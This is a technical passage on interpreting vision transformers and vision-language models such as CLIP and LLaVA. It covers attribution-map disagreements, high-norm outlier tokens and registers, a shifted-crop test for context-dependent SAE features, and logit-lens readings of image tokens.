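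The iERF also works for class-token features, which have no firing location on the image. For one labelled "green image", the evidence comes from green areas throughout the scene. LLaVA-1.5 passes only patch tokens to the language model, so none of the language model's image tokens corresponds to these class-token features.

Kim and colleagues repeated the insertion tests and again found that AttnLRP did best on CLIP, with integrated gradients close behind. They describe the iERF rankings as "generally" better than activation rankings across layers, a weaker claim than in the 2025 paper. They also report that features with distant evidence are rare in early layers and more common in deeper ones, but give no new count.

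For convolutional networks, the framework uses a different method, Sharing Ratio Decomposition. It splits a vector v into the parts that earlier positions contributed and gives each part a share according to how far it points in the direction of the whole:

$$\mu_i = \frac{\langle \hat v_i,\, v\rangle}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

If one position contributes (3, 0) and another contributes (0, 4), their sum is (3, 4) and their shares are 9/25 and 16/25. Using whole vectors avoids combining a separate score for each coordinate.

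On 752 ImageNet images, with the convolutional classifier ResNet50, the most strongly highlighted point of this method's map fell on or near the object about 95% of the time. Such results don't transfer to the CLIP features, for which Kim and colleagues used AttnLRP. A map also scores well on this measure if it highlights the object, whether or not the network relied on that object. For a feature like "despair", a map that correctly highlights the pills could fail if the person were chosen as the object.

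In the last part of the framework, Kim and colleagues estimated how much each concept in one layer of ResNet50 contributes to concepts in a later layer. They checked the estimates by removing or restoring concepts in order of importance, and integrated gradients did best in these tests. Restoring only some of the concepts sometimes raised the target concept above its normal level, because the concepts that suppress it were still missing. The same can happen with image patches, so an insertion curve may rise quickly because the patches that suppress the feature have not yet been restored.

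They built these links from cluster averages because their SAEs reconstructed ResNet50's vectors poorly. In six of the eight layers they compared, the SAE's relative error was above 1, which is worse than replacing every vector with zeros. These were not the CLIP SAEs, but they show why reconstruction needs checking before anyone traces a feature's causes, since an accurate ERF can't correct a dictionary that misrepresents the layer.

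### Why attribution maps disagree

In the three-patch example, attention added 3.15 to the wall token. Three calculations give different results for this step because they measure slightly different things. CP-LRP, an older LRP method for transformers, treats the attention weights as fixed and gives all 3.15 to the cat. AttnLRP gives 1.91 to the cat, 0.34 to the wall for its part in directing attention, and the remaining 0.90 to neither. Greying out the wall would lower the 3.15 by about 1.8 if the wall's scores became equal, and would leave it unchanged if they stayed the same.

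*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured such disagreements in BERT, a text model. The researchers removed one word at a time from film reviews, recorded how much the model's output changed, and compared these changes with each method's scores. On short reviews, the average correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On longer reviews, it was 0.26 for CP-LRP and 0.25 for AttnLRP.

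The ranking depended on the test. When You and colleagues removed many words from the short reviews in order of importance, AttnLRP separated important from unimportant words slightly better than CP-LRP. AttnLRP's success in the CLIP insertion tests therefore doesn't guarantee that its score for a single patch predicts the effect of removing that patch. These results come from text, so the exact correlations may not apply to images.

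They also show that AttnLRP can assign different credits for the same function, depending on the order of operations. For example, multiplying 2, 3 and 4 gives 24 in any order. If a network first multiplies 2 by 3, the method's equal split gives them credits of 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the credits are 12, 6 and 6. The order doesn't change the effect of removing any one of the numbers.

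Even with one method, a researcher has to combine the scores for a patch's many coordinates into one. Kim and colleagues give an example of two patches with scores (1, −1) and (0.4, 0.4). Adding the scores gives 0 and 0.8, so the second patch seems more important. Adding their absolute values gives 2 and 0.8, which reverses the order. For CLIP, they use the Euclidean length of each patch's score vector, which is about 1.4 and 0.6 here. Length discards the sign, so a patch that lowers a feature's activation can look like evidence for the feature.

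Some features depend very little on the pixels. Fel and colleagues found three DINOv2 features that fire in every image and mark tokens on the left, on the right or at the bottom. These features probably respond mainly to the position vector that the encoder adds to each patch. *Revisiting LRP* points out that existing LRP methods for transformers ignore position vectors and lose the credit that belongs to them. A map that assigns credit only to pixels would suggest that a position feature responds to visual content, when it may not.

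### Blank images and combined causes

Insertion tests and integrated gradients both start from a blank image, which is unlike CLIP's training images. A feature might respond to the sharp edge between a restored patch and the grey around it, or attention might behave differently when most tokens are identical. Removing one patch from a photograph keeps the rest of the scene intact but still leaves an unnatural hole. Repeating the test with black, grey and blurred replacements, or with patches from other photographs, would show how much the result depends on the replacement.

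Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, demonstrated a related problem in image classifiers. They optimised maps directly for the insertion score. These maps scored higher than those from other methods but were noisy and fragmented. When the researchers switched off the internal channels that had supported the classifier's decision on the original image, the convolutional networks kept about 80% of the insertion score. The networks were reaching the right answer on the partial images through other parts of the network.

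CaFE doesn't optimise its maps for the insertion score, so it is less likely to find such shortcuts. But a partly restored photograph could still activate a cat feature through different computations in the encoder than the full photograph does. Comparing the encoder's activations on the two images would help detect this.

A single map also can't show how patches work together. Take a feature that needs both pills and a frowning face. If a and b are 1 when the pills and face are visible and 0 when they are hidden, its value could be max(0, a + b − 1.5). Another feature responds fully to either one, with the value min(1, a + b). For an image with both, the methods give the following scores to each patch:

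| Method | Both needed (value 0.5) | Either is enough (value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Removing one patch | 0.5 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Exact Shapley value, which KernelSHAP estimates | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When either of two patches is enough to make a feature fire, removing one patch at a time identifies neither. Integrated gradients and Shapley values identify both, but they assign each patch half of the feature's value whether the feature needs both patches or just one. After the usual rescaling to the maximum, the heatmaps for these two cases would be identical.

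Four versions of the photograph would show whether a feature needs both the pills and the face or whether either is enough: one with both objects, one with only the pills, one with only the face, and one with neither. A feature that needs both is active only in the first version, while one for which either is enough is active in the first three. The number of versions doubles with each additional object, so it makes sense to use attribution to select a few candidates and then test their combinations.

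### Overlap can rise while evidence moves away

The growing number of mismatches in CLIP doesn't necessarily contradict the result from LLaVA-NeXT, where the average IoU was somewhat higher at the language model's last layer than at its eighth. IoU compares the firing location with the outline of a label, whereas the ERF compares it with the pixels that caused the feature to fire. A feature that fires on the wall because of a cat can have a high IoU with the wall's outline even though the pixels that caused it to fire are elsewhere.

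Average IoU can also rise while it falls for a minority of features. Suppose 100 features all have an IoU of 0.30 at an early layer. At a later layer, 86 of them rise to 0.44 and the other 14 fall to 0.05 because they now fire far from what their labels describe. The average still rises to 0.39. If the labelling pipeline leaves scattered features unlabelled, the average excludes them, which could make the increase larger.

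The layers aren't comparable either. Layer 8 of LLaVA-NeXT's language model comes after the whole vision encoder, so its image tokens have already been through the layers where Han and colleagues found the most mismatches. In the language model, each token takes in information only from earlier tokens. A token in the top row of a single image grid therefore can't take in anything from the rows below, though it may already carry information about them from the encoder.

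To settle the question, a researcher could compute ERFs for features at several layers of the language model and measure both the IoU and the number of mismatches. The attribution would have to continue through the projector and the vision encoder. If it stopped at the image tokens entering the language model, it might identify the token over the wall as the source, even though the encoder had put information about the cat into that token.

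## Background patches that carry information about the whole image

The "despair" feature activates on a patch of floor because of things elsewhere in the picture. Many vision encoders produce such mismatches fairly regularly. They give a few patches of sky, wall or floor very long vectors that describe the whole image and contain little information about the patch itself. An SAE feature with a clear meaning, such as "dog", can therefore activate on a patch of empty sky.

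### Outlier tokens and registers

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of these outlier tokens. In the largest DINOv2 encoder, most patch tokens had a norm below 100 at the output, but 2.37% had one above 150. The outliers became distinct around layer 15 of 40 and appeared only after the first third of training. They tended to lie on patches that looked much like their neighbours, as in a uniform background.

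To find out what the outliers contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models to make predictions from a single token.

| Prediction from one token | Ordinary patch token | Outlier token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch's position, accuracy | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| The patch's pixels, error | 18.4 | 25.2 | – |
| ImageNet class, accuracy | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Bird species, accuracy | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |
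| Car model, accuracy | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

A patch of road contains nothing that identifies a car, so the outlier token must have taken in information from other patches. Comparing it with a randomly chosen ordinary token somewhat exaggerates the difference, because that token may also lie on the background. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) instead used a token from the centre of the image, which is more likely to lie on the main object. In a much smaller DINOv2 encoder, with 24 layers instead of 40, the central token gave an ImageNet accuracy of 73.3%, compared with 84.5% for an outlier token.

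Darcet and colleagues concluded that large encoders learn to use redundant patches to store information about the whole image. To provide other storage, they added a few extra tokens, called registers, which don't correspond to any patch, start from learned values and are discarded after the last layer. Encoders trained with registers no longer had outliers among their patch tokens. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts, but they used four in their main experiments.

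Removing the outliers kept performance on standard tasks about the same or raised it slightly, but it didn't always make patch tokens better at locating objects. On one set of photographs, a method that finds objects by comparing patch vectors improved from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 but fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%, with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

### Registers without retraining

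Jiang and colleagues found a way to avoid the expense of retraining a large encoder. In OpenCLIP, they traced the outliers to a handful of neurons with high values on every outlier token. They copied each neuron's highest value in the image to a token of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The long vector then appeared at the chosen token. When they chose an extra, initially blank token, it worked much like a trained register.

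The encoder needs somewhere to store information about the whole image. Setting the neurons to zero without providing a register lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%.

Jiang and colleagues also added such a register to the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a vision-language model. The model's average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, and bright spots on irrelevant background disappeared from maps of the language model's attention to the image. The language model never received the register, so the outliers' contents were apparently unnecessary for these benchmarks. They did not test whether SAE features also moved back to the objects.

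Another of their experiments used objects with a different word written on them, which often tricks CLIP into misclassifying them. Moving the outliers onto the writing cut the trick's success rate from 50.5% to 7.5%, about as much as painting over the words. An outlier token therefore seems to lose most of the information about its own patch.

One register may not be enough for newer encoders. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a much more severe outlier problem in SigLIP2, an image encoder that is common in recent vision-language models and has no trained registers. The researchers had to apply the added-register method to SigLIP2 twice. Some new designs include registers from the start, such as *ViT-5* (2026), which has four.

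### Which claims hold for other encoders

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2023 experiments and extended them to other models. These included Swin and PVT, two hierarchical designs that reduce the resolution of the grid from stage to stage.

| Claim from 2023 | Result of the reassessment |
|---|---|
| Tokens that attract unusual attention have large norms | True for the largest DINOv2, but not for the next size down |
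| Outliers appear in large models | True, but several small models have them too, including OpenCLIP-B |
| Outliers lie on patches that resemble their neighbours | True for the ordinary vision transformers with outliers, but not for PVT |
| Outliers hold little local information | Mostly true for ordinary vision transformers, but mixed for Swin and PVT |
| Outliers classify the image better than ordinary tokens | True for OpenCLIP-B (69.5% against 59.2%), but false for PVT (63.5% against 69.3%) |
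| Registers remove the artifacts | True for DINOv2, the only family with public versions for comparison |

The results support the 2023 account for the kind of encoder that CLIP uses, but a large norm alone doesn't prove that a token carries information about the whole image. In PVT, a linear model could predict the exact position of every outlier token, the opposite of what Darcet and colleagues found in DINOv2.

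### How outliers distort an SAE's heatmaps

Leaving offsets aside, a feature's value before the sparsity step is the token's length, or norm, times its alignment with the feature's direction. For example, a patch on a dog with a norm of 50 and an alignment of 0.5 with the "dog" feature has a value of 25. An outlier token in the sky with an alignment of only 0.2 but a norm of 500 has a value of 100. On a heatmap scaled to its maximum, the sky is four times as bright as the dog. A threshold of 30% would remove the dog, and a labelling model given only the most active patches would receive a patch of sky.

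Because the SAE's loss gives more weight to longer vectors, outliers also affect which features it learns. If 2.37% of tokens have vectors ten times as long as the rest, and the relative error is the same for all tokens, that 2.37% accounts for 71% of the squared error. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) trained SAEs on several encoders and found results consistent with this. For CLIP-B/16, the SAE failed to explain 9.9% of the variance over all tokens but only 2.1% on outliers, even though it used 13 features per outlier, compared with an average of 30 per token overall.

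These tokens are also easy to mislabel. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, trained separate SAEs on register tokens and high-norm patch tokens in DINOv2. They concluded that the high-norm tokens mainly carry texture and background, contrary to the 2023 account. But a vision-language model labelled each feature from the patches where it fired most, so features that fire on background would get background labels whatever else the tokens contain. A comparison with CLIP's text concepts agreed with the labels. However, the researchers used the smallest public DINOv2, in which Baxevanakis and colleagues found no true outliers, and counted the 2.37% of tokens with the largest norms as high-norm. Their results may therefore describe ordinary tokens with larger norms.

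### The shifted-crop test

Ro and colleagues looked for a way to separate features tied to a patch's contents from features that depend on the wider image. They reasoned that a feature of the first kind should stay on the same piece of the picture when its surroundings change slightly. Their test works as follows for CLIP-B/16, which divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid:

1. Take the five images on which the feature is most active.
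2. Resize each to 240 by 240 pixels, one patch larger than the encoder's input in each direction.
3. Cut one 224-pixel crop from the top left corner and another from the bottom right. The crops share 13 by 13 patches with identical pixels.
4. Run the encoder and the SAE on both crops, and keep the feature's values on the 169 shared patches.
5. Divide each map by its total, so that its values add up to 1.
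6. Compute the earth mover's distance (EMD) between the two maps. If activation were a pile of earth, this would be the least work needed to reshape one map into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance in patches.

Between the crops, each shared patch moves by one row and one column in the encoder's grid. The only other difference is that the 27 patches along two edges change.

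The average distance, divided by the diagonal of the shared grid, is the Contextual Dependency Score (CDS):

$$\mathrm{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{k\,D_{\mathrm{grid}}} \sum_{m=1}^{k} \mathrm{EMD}\bigl(\mathcal{N}(M^{(m)}_{j,1}),\, \mathcal{N}(M^{(m)}_{j,2})\bigr), \qquad D_{\mathrm{grid}} = (p-s)\sqrt{2}$$

Here M is the activation map of feature j on one crop of image m, N is M divided by its total, k is the number of images, p is the width of the grid, and s is the shift, measured in patches. With p = 14 and s = 1, the diagonal is 18.4.

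Suppose a "fur" feature has the values 8 and 2 on two neighbouring patches in the first crop, and 6 and 4 on the same patches in the second. After dividing each value by its crop's total, 0.2 of the activation has moved by one patch, so the distance is 0.2 and the score for this image is 0.2/18.4 = 0.01. Another feature fires on a single patch of wall in the first crop, and three rows lower and four columns further right in the second. Its distance is 5, so its score is 5/18.4 = 0.27.

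Before scoring features, Ro and colleagues checked whether outlier tokens move in this way. They measured how much the class token attends to each patch in the last layer and compared the two crops, separately for outliers and other tokens. Over 1,000 images, the average distance in CLIP-B/16 was 5.39 patches for outliers and 2.50 for other tokens. The difference was larger in DINOv2, at 6.96 against 0.61. A one-patch shift often moves the outliers elsewhere, although the pixels under them haven't changed. Part of the difference could come from the small number of outliers, because losing one bright token changes a much larger share of a sparse map than of a map spread over the whole image. Repeating the comparison with equally small sets of high-attention ordinary tokens would show how large this effect is.

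Most features had low scores, but each encoder also had a separate group with high ones. Ro and colleagues set the boundary by eye, at 0.14 for CLIP-B/16, which put 7,247 of its 24,576 features in the high group. The high group's average activation was 83.5 on outlier tokens and 1.7 on ordinary tokens. The low group averaged 10.4 on outlier tokens and 31.5 on ordinary tokens. This is good evidence that many features with unstable maps come from outlier tokens.

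### Removing stable and unstable features

Ro and colleagues then subtracted each group's contribution from the patch tokens and trained linear models on what remained. One model classified the image from the average of its patch tokens, another assigned a class to every pixel (segmentation), and a third estimated depth. Segmentation was scored by intersection over union (IoU), averaged over classes.

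| Encoder | Features removed | Classification | Segmentation | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | None | 74.8% | 25.9 | 0.884 |
| CLIP-B/16 | High score | 75.5% | 26.0 | 0.862 |
| CLIP-B/16 | Low score | 64.9% | 11.7 | 0.948 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | None | 80.7% | 24.9 | 0.806 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | High score | 82.1% | 24.0 | 0.789 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | Low score | 82.9% | 15.5 | 0.883 |

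Segmentation depended heavily on the low-scoring features in both encoders, as one would expect if these features describe their own patches. The same was true of DINOv2, SigLIP2 and DeiT3, which was trained on image labels. Removing the high-scoring features changed little. This doesn't prove that whole-scene information is unimportant for depth, because the linear model also received the unmodified class token.

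The comparison isn't entirely fair because the low group is larger and much more active on ordinary patches. Removing random features with the same total activation would show how much of the loss is due to the amount of activation removed.

Surprisingly, removing either group improved classification accuracy for CLIP-L/14-336px, the type of encoder LLaVA-1.5 uses. It is the only one of the three CLIP encoders in which low-scoring features were more active on outliers (89.3) than on ordinary tokens (50.9). Ro and colleagues suggest that its outliers share features with the many background patches that also have raised norms. A low score is therefore weaker evidence in LLaVA-1.5 that a feature is inactive on outliers. LLaVA-1.5 takes its patch tokens from the layer before the one Ro and colleagues studied, so the exact figures may differ.

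### Stable maps that depend on distant pixels

A low score shows that the map stays in place, but not where the evidence for it comes from. Suppose a feature fires on the wall above the sofa because there is a cat in the picture, and both crops contain the wall and the cat. If the encoder copies information about the cat to the same patch of wall each time, the score is zero, even though the effective receptive field would be on the cat. Finding this dependence requires changing the cat. A larger shift wouldn't help much, because objects near the centre remain in both crops even at six patches, the largest shift Ro and colleagues tried in their attention test.

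The formula has other limitations. Because it divides each map by its total, a feature whose activation falls from 10 to 1 on the same patch also scores zero. If the activation falls to zero on all the shared patches, the distance is undefined. A feature that responds only to one position in the encoder's grid would move one row and one column relative to the picture, a distance of 1.41. Its score would be 0.08, low enough to count as local in CLIP-B/16, even though its activation doesn't depend on what the patch shows.

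Five images are also a small sample. If the wall feature from the worked example jumped in two of them and stayed in place in the other three, its score would be 0.11, again below the boundary. The score works best for flagging unstable features among thousands, and a feature with a low score still needs an evidence test.

### Masks, norm filters and registers

The simplest remedy is to leave outlier tokens out of the heatmap and mark their positions as missing. This removes the most misleading bright spots and loses little of the heatmap, since outliers usually make up only a few percent of the image. The SAE's dictionary stays the same, however, so features learned from outliers may still fire weakly on ordinary tokens.

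Removing the tokens from the model is riskier because it can change the behaviour that the researcher wants to explain. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied how the language model in LLaVA-1.5 uses these tokens. Three to five tokens per image had a norm above 100 in the encoder. While the model generated its answer, each received 1.13% of the attention on average, compared with 0.15% for an ordinary image token. Given only these tokens, the model did well on questions about the overall content of simple images. Removing them improved its performance on questions about local detail.

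*See What You Are Told* (2025) seems to contradict this. In its experiments, blocking text tokens from attending to image tokens that receive unusually high attention had little effect on performance. Luo and colleagues point out that such tokens can arise in the encoder or in the language model. The two kinds have large values in different coordinates of their vectors, so experiments that select tokens by the language model's usual coordinates may fail to separate them.

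Norm filters need a cutoff, and no single value works for every encoder. Ro and colleagues used 60 for CLIP-B/16, 150 for the base version of SigLIP2 and 500 for the base version of DeiT3. Selecting a fixed percentage of tokens with the highest norms avoids choosing a cutoff, but it always selects some tokens, even in an encoder without outliers. A histogram of the norms shows whether there is a separate group of high-norm tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, each image token comes from one patch, so the researcher can find the outliers in the encoder and use their indices to locate the corresponding image tokens.

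Masks and norm filters miss information that has moved to a token with an ordinary norm, and registers don't fully prevent such moves. Fel and colleagues found their "Elsewhere" features, which fire around an animal but depend on its presence, in a DINOv2 encoder with four registers. Hundreds of other features in the same dictionary fired only on the registers, and many responded to properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur or artistic style. So registers can take over some of the global information while ordinary patches still carry the rest.

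Researchers could also use the neurons that Jiang and colleagues identified to test a suspicious heatmap directly. They would use these neurons to move the outlier from the sky to another background patch, then run the SAE again. If the "dog" feature moves with the outlier, its place on the heatmap depends on where the encoder stores information. If the feature stays in the sky, the outlier isn't the cause, and the researchers have to look for the evidence elsewhere in the image.

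## Reading image tokens inside the language model with words

Inside the language model, image tokens pass through the same layers as text tokens, so a researcher can try to describe them with a vocabulary learned from text. The *logit lens* multiplies an image token's vector by the matrix the model uses to choose its next word, and lists the words with the highest scores. A researcher can also use an SAE trained only on text, whose features often already have written descriptions. With either method, the researcher doesn't have to guess a label from the highlighted patches. But the words can describe the object in an image region only if the tokens over that object still carry information about it.

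### Removing an object's tokens

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) tested this in LLaVA-1.5. The researchers used simple photographs from COCO, a large collection with labelled objects, and the target object covered about 2–4% of each picture. They kept a photograph only if the model identified the object in the original and failed to when noise covered the object. This excludes cases where the model guesses the object from its surroundings.

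They then replaced some of the image tokens with an average image token before the language model received them. The model had to describe the image, say whether the object was present, or answer a question such as "What is on the bed?". The table shows how many of its correct answers became wrong.

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
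| Object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Object and two tokens on each side | 60 | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| Highest integrated gradients | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Outlier tokens | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

The comparison with integrated gradients is the strictest test because that method chose the tokens that seemed to contribute most to the answer "Yes". Replacing 40 of those tokens still did less damage than replacing 33 on and around the object. Replacing the outlier tokens had little effect, which is evidence against the idea that LLaVA identifies objects mainly from those few background patches.

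According to the paper's summary, accuracy drops by over 70% when object tokens are removed, but that figure comes from removing the adjacent tokens as well. Replacing only the object's own tokens changed a third of the descriptions. Information about the object therefore seems to extend slightly beyond its outline, so a heatmap that goes one token past the edge isn't necessarily wrong.

The LLaVA-1.5 sample may also be small. The percentages for descriptions and yes/no questions all match fractions with a denominator of 39 or 41, which suggests about 40 photographs, although 4,318 passed the filters. The yes/no results for a second model, LLaVA-Phi, are consistent with a sample of 488 and show the same pattern. Replacing the object tokens and those next to them changed 86% of the answers, compared with 27% for 40 tokens selected by gradient and none for 40 random tokens.

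### Words that emerge with depth

To read the tokens, Neo and colleagues used the logit lens, which researchers had developed for text models. If h is a token's vector after layer ℓ and W is the model's output matrix, the method computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell)$$

which gives a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, and a token on the cat gets the logits 3 for "cat", 1 for "sofa" and 0 for "the". The probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Repeating this for every image token and plotting the probability of "cat" gives a heatmap for that word, with no SAE to train.

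Neo and colleagues found that many image tokens in LLaVA's later layers could be decoded into words for what their patches showed. There was little reason to expect this, because a language model learns to turn the vector at a text position into the next word, but LLaVA is never trained to predict a word at an image position. In 170 photographs with larger objects, the object's name was the top word for an average of 23.7% of its tokens, measured at the best layer for each photograph. The best layer averaged 25.7 out of 33. In the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B, the figure was 6.5%, and the best layer averaged 25.1 out of 29.

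These percentages are higher than they would be at any fixed layer, because the best layer was chosen separately for each photograph. Requiring the object's exact name also lowers them by excluding other accurate descriptions. For example, tokens over a patterned sweater gave fragments of the words "sweater" and "diamond", which describe the patches well but wouldn't match the label "person".

Some words appeared in the wrong part of the image. In a picture of apples, the logit lens decoded several background tokens as numbers, possibly the number of apples. Replacing those tokens with the average token didn't change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared in the logit lens. Neo and colleagues suggest that the language model produces such words as a by-product. A heatmap for the number would highlight patches that neither supplied the count nor affected the description.

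They also tested when the model uses the object's tokens, by preventing the last position, where the answer appears, from attending to those tokens and adjacent ones. Doing this in layers 1 to 10 had no effect. Doing it in layers 15 to 24 reduced accuracy on the open questions to 82% of its original level, and doing it in all layers reduced accuracy to 67%. The model therefore takes some object information directly from the image tokens in the middle and later layers, where the words become readable. This doesn't contradict "Line of Sight", which tested only whether LLaVA-NeXT's descriptions stayed coherent without image tokens in its later layers.

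### How many image tokens name an object

The logit lens can miss information in early layers because those layers don't yet represent tokens in the form that the output matrix decodes. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) instead compared image tokens with the language model's input vectors for words. For each image token, they listed the five words whose vectors pointed in the most similar direction and checked whether the label of a COCO object was among them.

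About 2% of the tokens inside an object's bounding box had the correct label at the input. The share rose to about 10% after the seventh layer and then levelled off. Tokens with a correct object label always made up less than 7% of all image tokens.

For a cat that covers 60 tokens, 10% would be six tokens. Even if no other token in the image were read as "cat", the IoU between a heatmap of these six and the cat would be only 0.10. The other 54 tokens might still hold information about its fur, colour or pose. A bounding box also contains some background, whose tokens shouldn't have the label, so the share is low partly because it is measured over the whole box.

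Some tokens seem to hold little useful information. Fan and colleagues found that about 40% of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens fell into groups that were nearly the same from one image to the next. Removing the largest of these groups, about 30% of all tokens, raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7. Removing the same number of other tokens at random lowered it to 50.1.

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, reached a much more optimistic figure by comparing image tokens with words in context. They ran about three million captions through each language model and stored the words' vectors at eight layers. For each image token, they looked up the most similar stored vectors. In one example, the closest match for a token on a building was "stories" in a caption about a "building with many stories". The word's input vector alone doesn't show whether it means floors or tales.

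GPT-5 judged whether any of the five words closest to each image token fitted the image. Averaged over 15 models and all the layers studied, 68% of the tokens passed, compared with 32% for input word vectors and 24% for the logit lens. GPT-5's judgements agreed substantially with those of the researchers, who checked 1,020 cases.

The 68% and the 7% are based on different criteria. Fan and colleagues required the name of an annotated object. GPT-5 could accept a colour, a texture, a related idea or something elsewhere in the image, and the region it assessed included the eight surrounding tokens. A token on the wall whose closest word is "cat" could therefore count as interpretable if there was a cat elsewhere in the image. The 68% is good evidence that most image tokens resemble language about the picture, but it doesn't measure how many words appear in the right place.

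### Attention to earlier tokens only

Part of what a word or feature at an image token can represent depends on that token's place in the sequence. Most language models use causal attention, in which each position takes in only itself and earlier positions. The model adds a mask M to the attention scores before the softmax:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V, \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i \ge j \\ -\infty & \text{if } i < j \end{cases}$$

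Q and K produce the score between each pair of tokens, V holds the content that tokens pass on, and d is the length of the vectors in Q and K. Adding minus infinity to the score of a later token j gives it a weight of zero at token i.

In the earlier three-patch example, which had no mask, the cat feature had values of 2.15 on the wall, 0.33 on the cat and 1.30 on the sofa. With causal attention and the order wall, cat, sofa, the wall token can't attend to the cat, so its value falls to zero. The cat token now divides its attention between two tokens instead of three, which raises its value to 1. The sofa token comes last, so its value stays at 1.30, and the sofa replaces the wall as the brightest spot in the heatmap. In the mirrored photograph, the wall would come last and its value would be 2.15 again.

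In LLaVA-1.5's 24 by 24 grid, the first image token attends to no other image tokens, while the last attends to all 575 before it. A feature the language model computes from two objects can fire only at or after the later one, which could pull heatmaps toward the bottom right. This limit doesn't apply to information the vision encoder has already mixed into the tokens. Flipping the photograph vertically and horizontally would help show whether a feature's position depends on token order.

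The same photograph can also give different heatmaps depending on whether the question comes before or after the image, because image tokens can attend to the question only if it comes first.

Some models, such as Google's PaliGemma and Gemma 3, lift the causal mask within the image, so image tokens can attend to one another in both directions. A researcher can test any other model by changing only the last image token at the language model's input and checking whether the vectors of earlier image tokens change, which a causal mask would prevent.

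Experiments suggest that attention between image tokens matters for some tasks and not others. When Neo and colleagues stopped the last row of image tokens from attending to the rows above it, LLaVA-1.5 answered their questions about objects just as well. This suggests that the model doesn't rely on the last row to summarize the whole image when answering such questions.

Fan and colleagues disabled the output of attention at all image tokens and retrained the model. Its score on general questions stayed at 58.7, and its score on reading text in images fell from 36.9 to 35.4. Its score on tasks that require finding a described object fell from 54.0 to 37.2. For those tasks, an image token inside the language model may need to hold more than the contents of its own patch. The extra information would help the model find "the cup next to the cat", but it would make the cup's token harder to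 read as a description of the cup alone.

### Training tokens to name their own patch

Instead of looking for words at image tokens, a researcher can train the model to put them there. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, did this with an additional loss on the logit lens output. They used bounding boxes to divide the image tokens P into those on an object, P′, and the rest. For the object's name v, the loss is

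$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LLL}} = \frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{s \in P'} -\log p(v \mid h_s) \;+\; \frac{1}{|P \setminus P'|}\sum_{s \in P \setminus P'} -\log\bigl(1 - p(v \mid h_s)\bigr)$$

The first term raises the word's probability inside the box, and the second lowers it outside. Suppose two tokens on the cat give "cat" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, and the only token outside the box gives it 0.1. The first term is the average of 0.69 and 1.39, or 1.04. The second is 0.11, so the loss is 1.15. Because the formula averages the two groups separately, a small object has as much influence on the loss as the large background around it.

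Esmaeilkhani and Latecki added half of this loss to the usual loss for predicting text, and fine-tuned two models with and without it.

| Test | Model | Before fine-tuning | Usual loss | With the added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining a described object, IoU | LLaVA-1.5 | 59.4% | 61.2% | 67.8% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 63.2% | 65.1% | 71.2% |
| Saying whether an object is present, accuracy | LLaVA-1.5 | 86.2% | 90.0% | 92.4% |
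| | Qwen2.5-VL | 86.8% | 90.5% | 93.9% |
| Pointing to an object's centre, median error in pixels | LLaVA-1.5 | 13.60 | 12.95 | 9.21 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 7.07 | 6.95 | 6.30 |

The outlines come from the logit lens heatmaps, which the loss was designed to sharpen, so their improvement shows that the training worked but is unsurprising. The pointing test is more informative because the model had to write coordinates as text, for kinds of objects that weren't in the fine-tuning data. Scores on general questions about images hardly changed.

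The loss applies to the last layer, where image tokens can no longer affect the answer, so the final heatmap can't itself help the model point. Any benefit has to come from changes the loss causes in earlier layers. The heatmap also describes only the retrained model, so it can't explain how the original LLaVA-1.5 processed the same photograph.

The box can also include background. For example, much of the box around a cat with an outstretched tail may be sofa, and the loss trains those sofa tokens to produce the word "cat" as well. Outlines would be more precise labels, but they take more work to collect.

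### An SAE that has seen only text

The logit lens can produce only words and word fragments from the model's vocabulary, and it works best near the end of the network. SAEs trained on a language model's text tokens can be applied at any layer. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) used such SAEs in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* to find the depth at which image tokens start to resemble text.

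They joined a CLIP encoder to Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and trained only the single matrix between them. Because the language model didn't change, they could use Gemma Scope, a published set of SAEs for its text activations. If they had also trained the language model, the SAEs might have failed simply because the model had changed.

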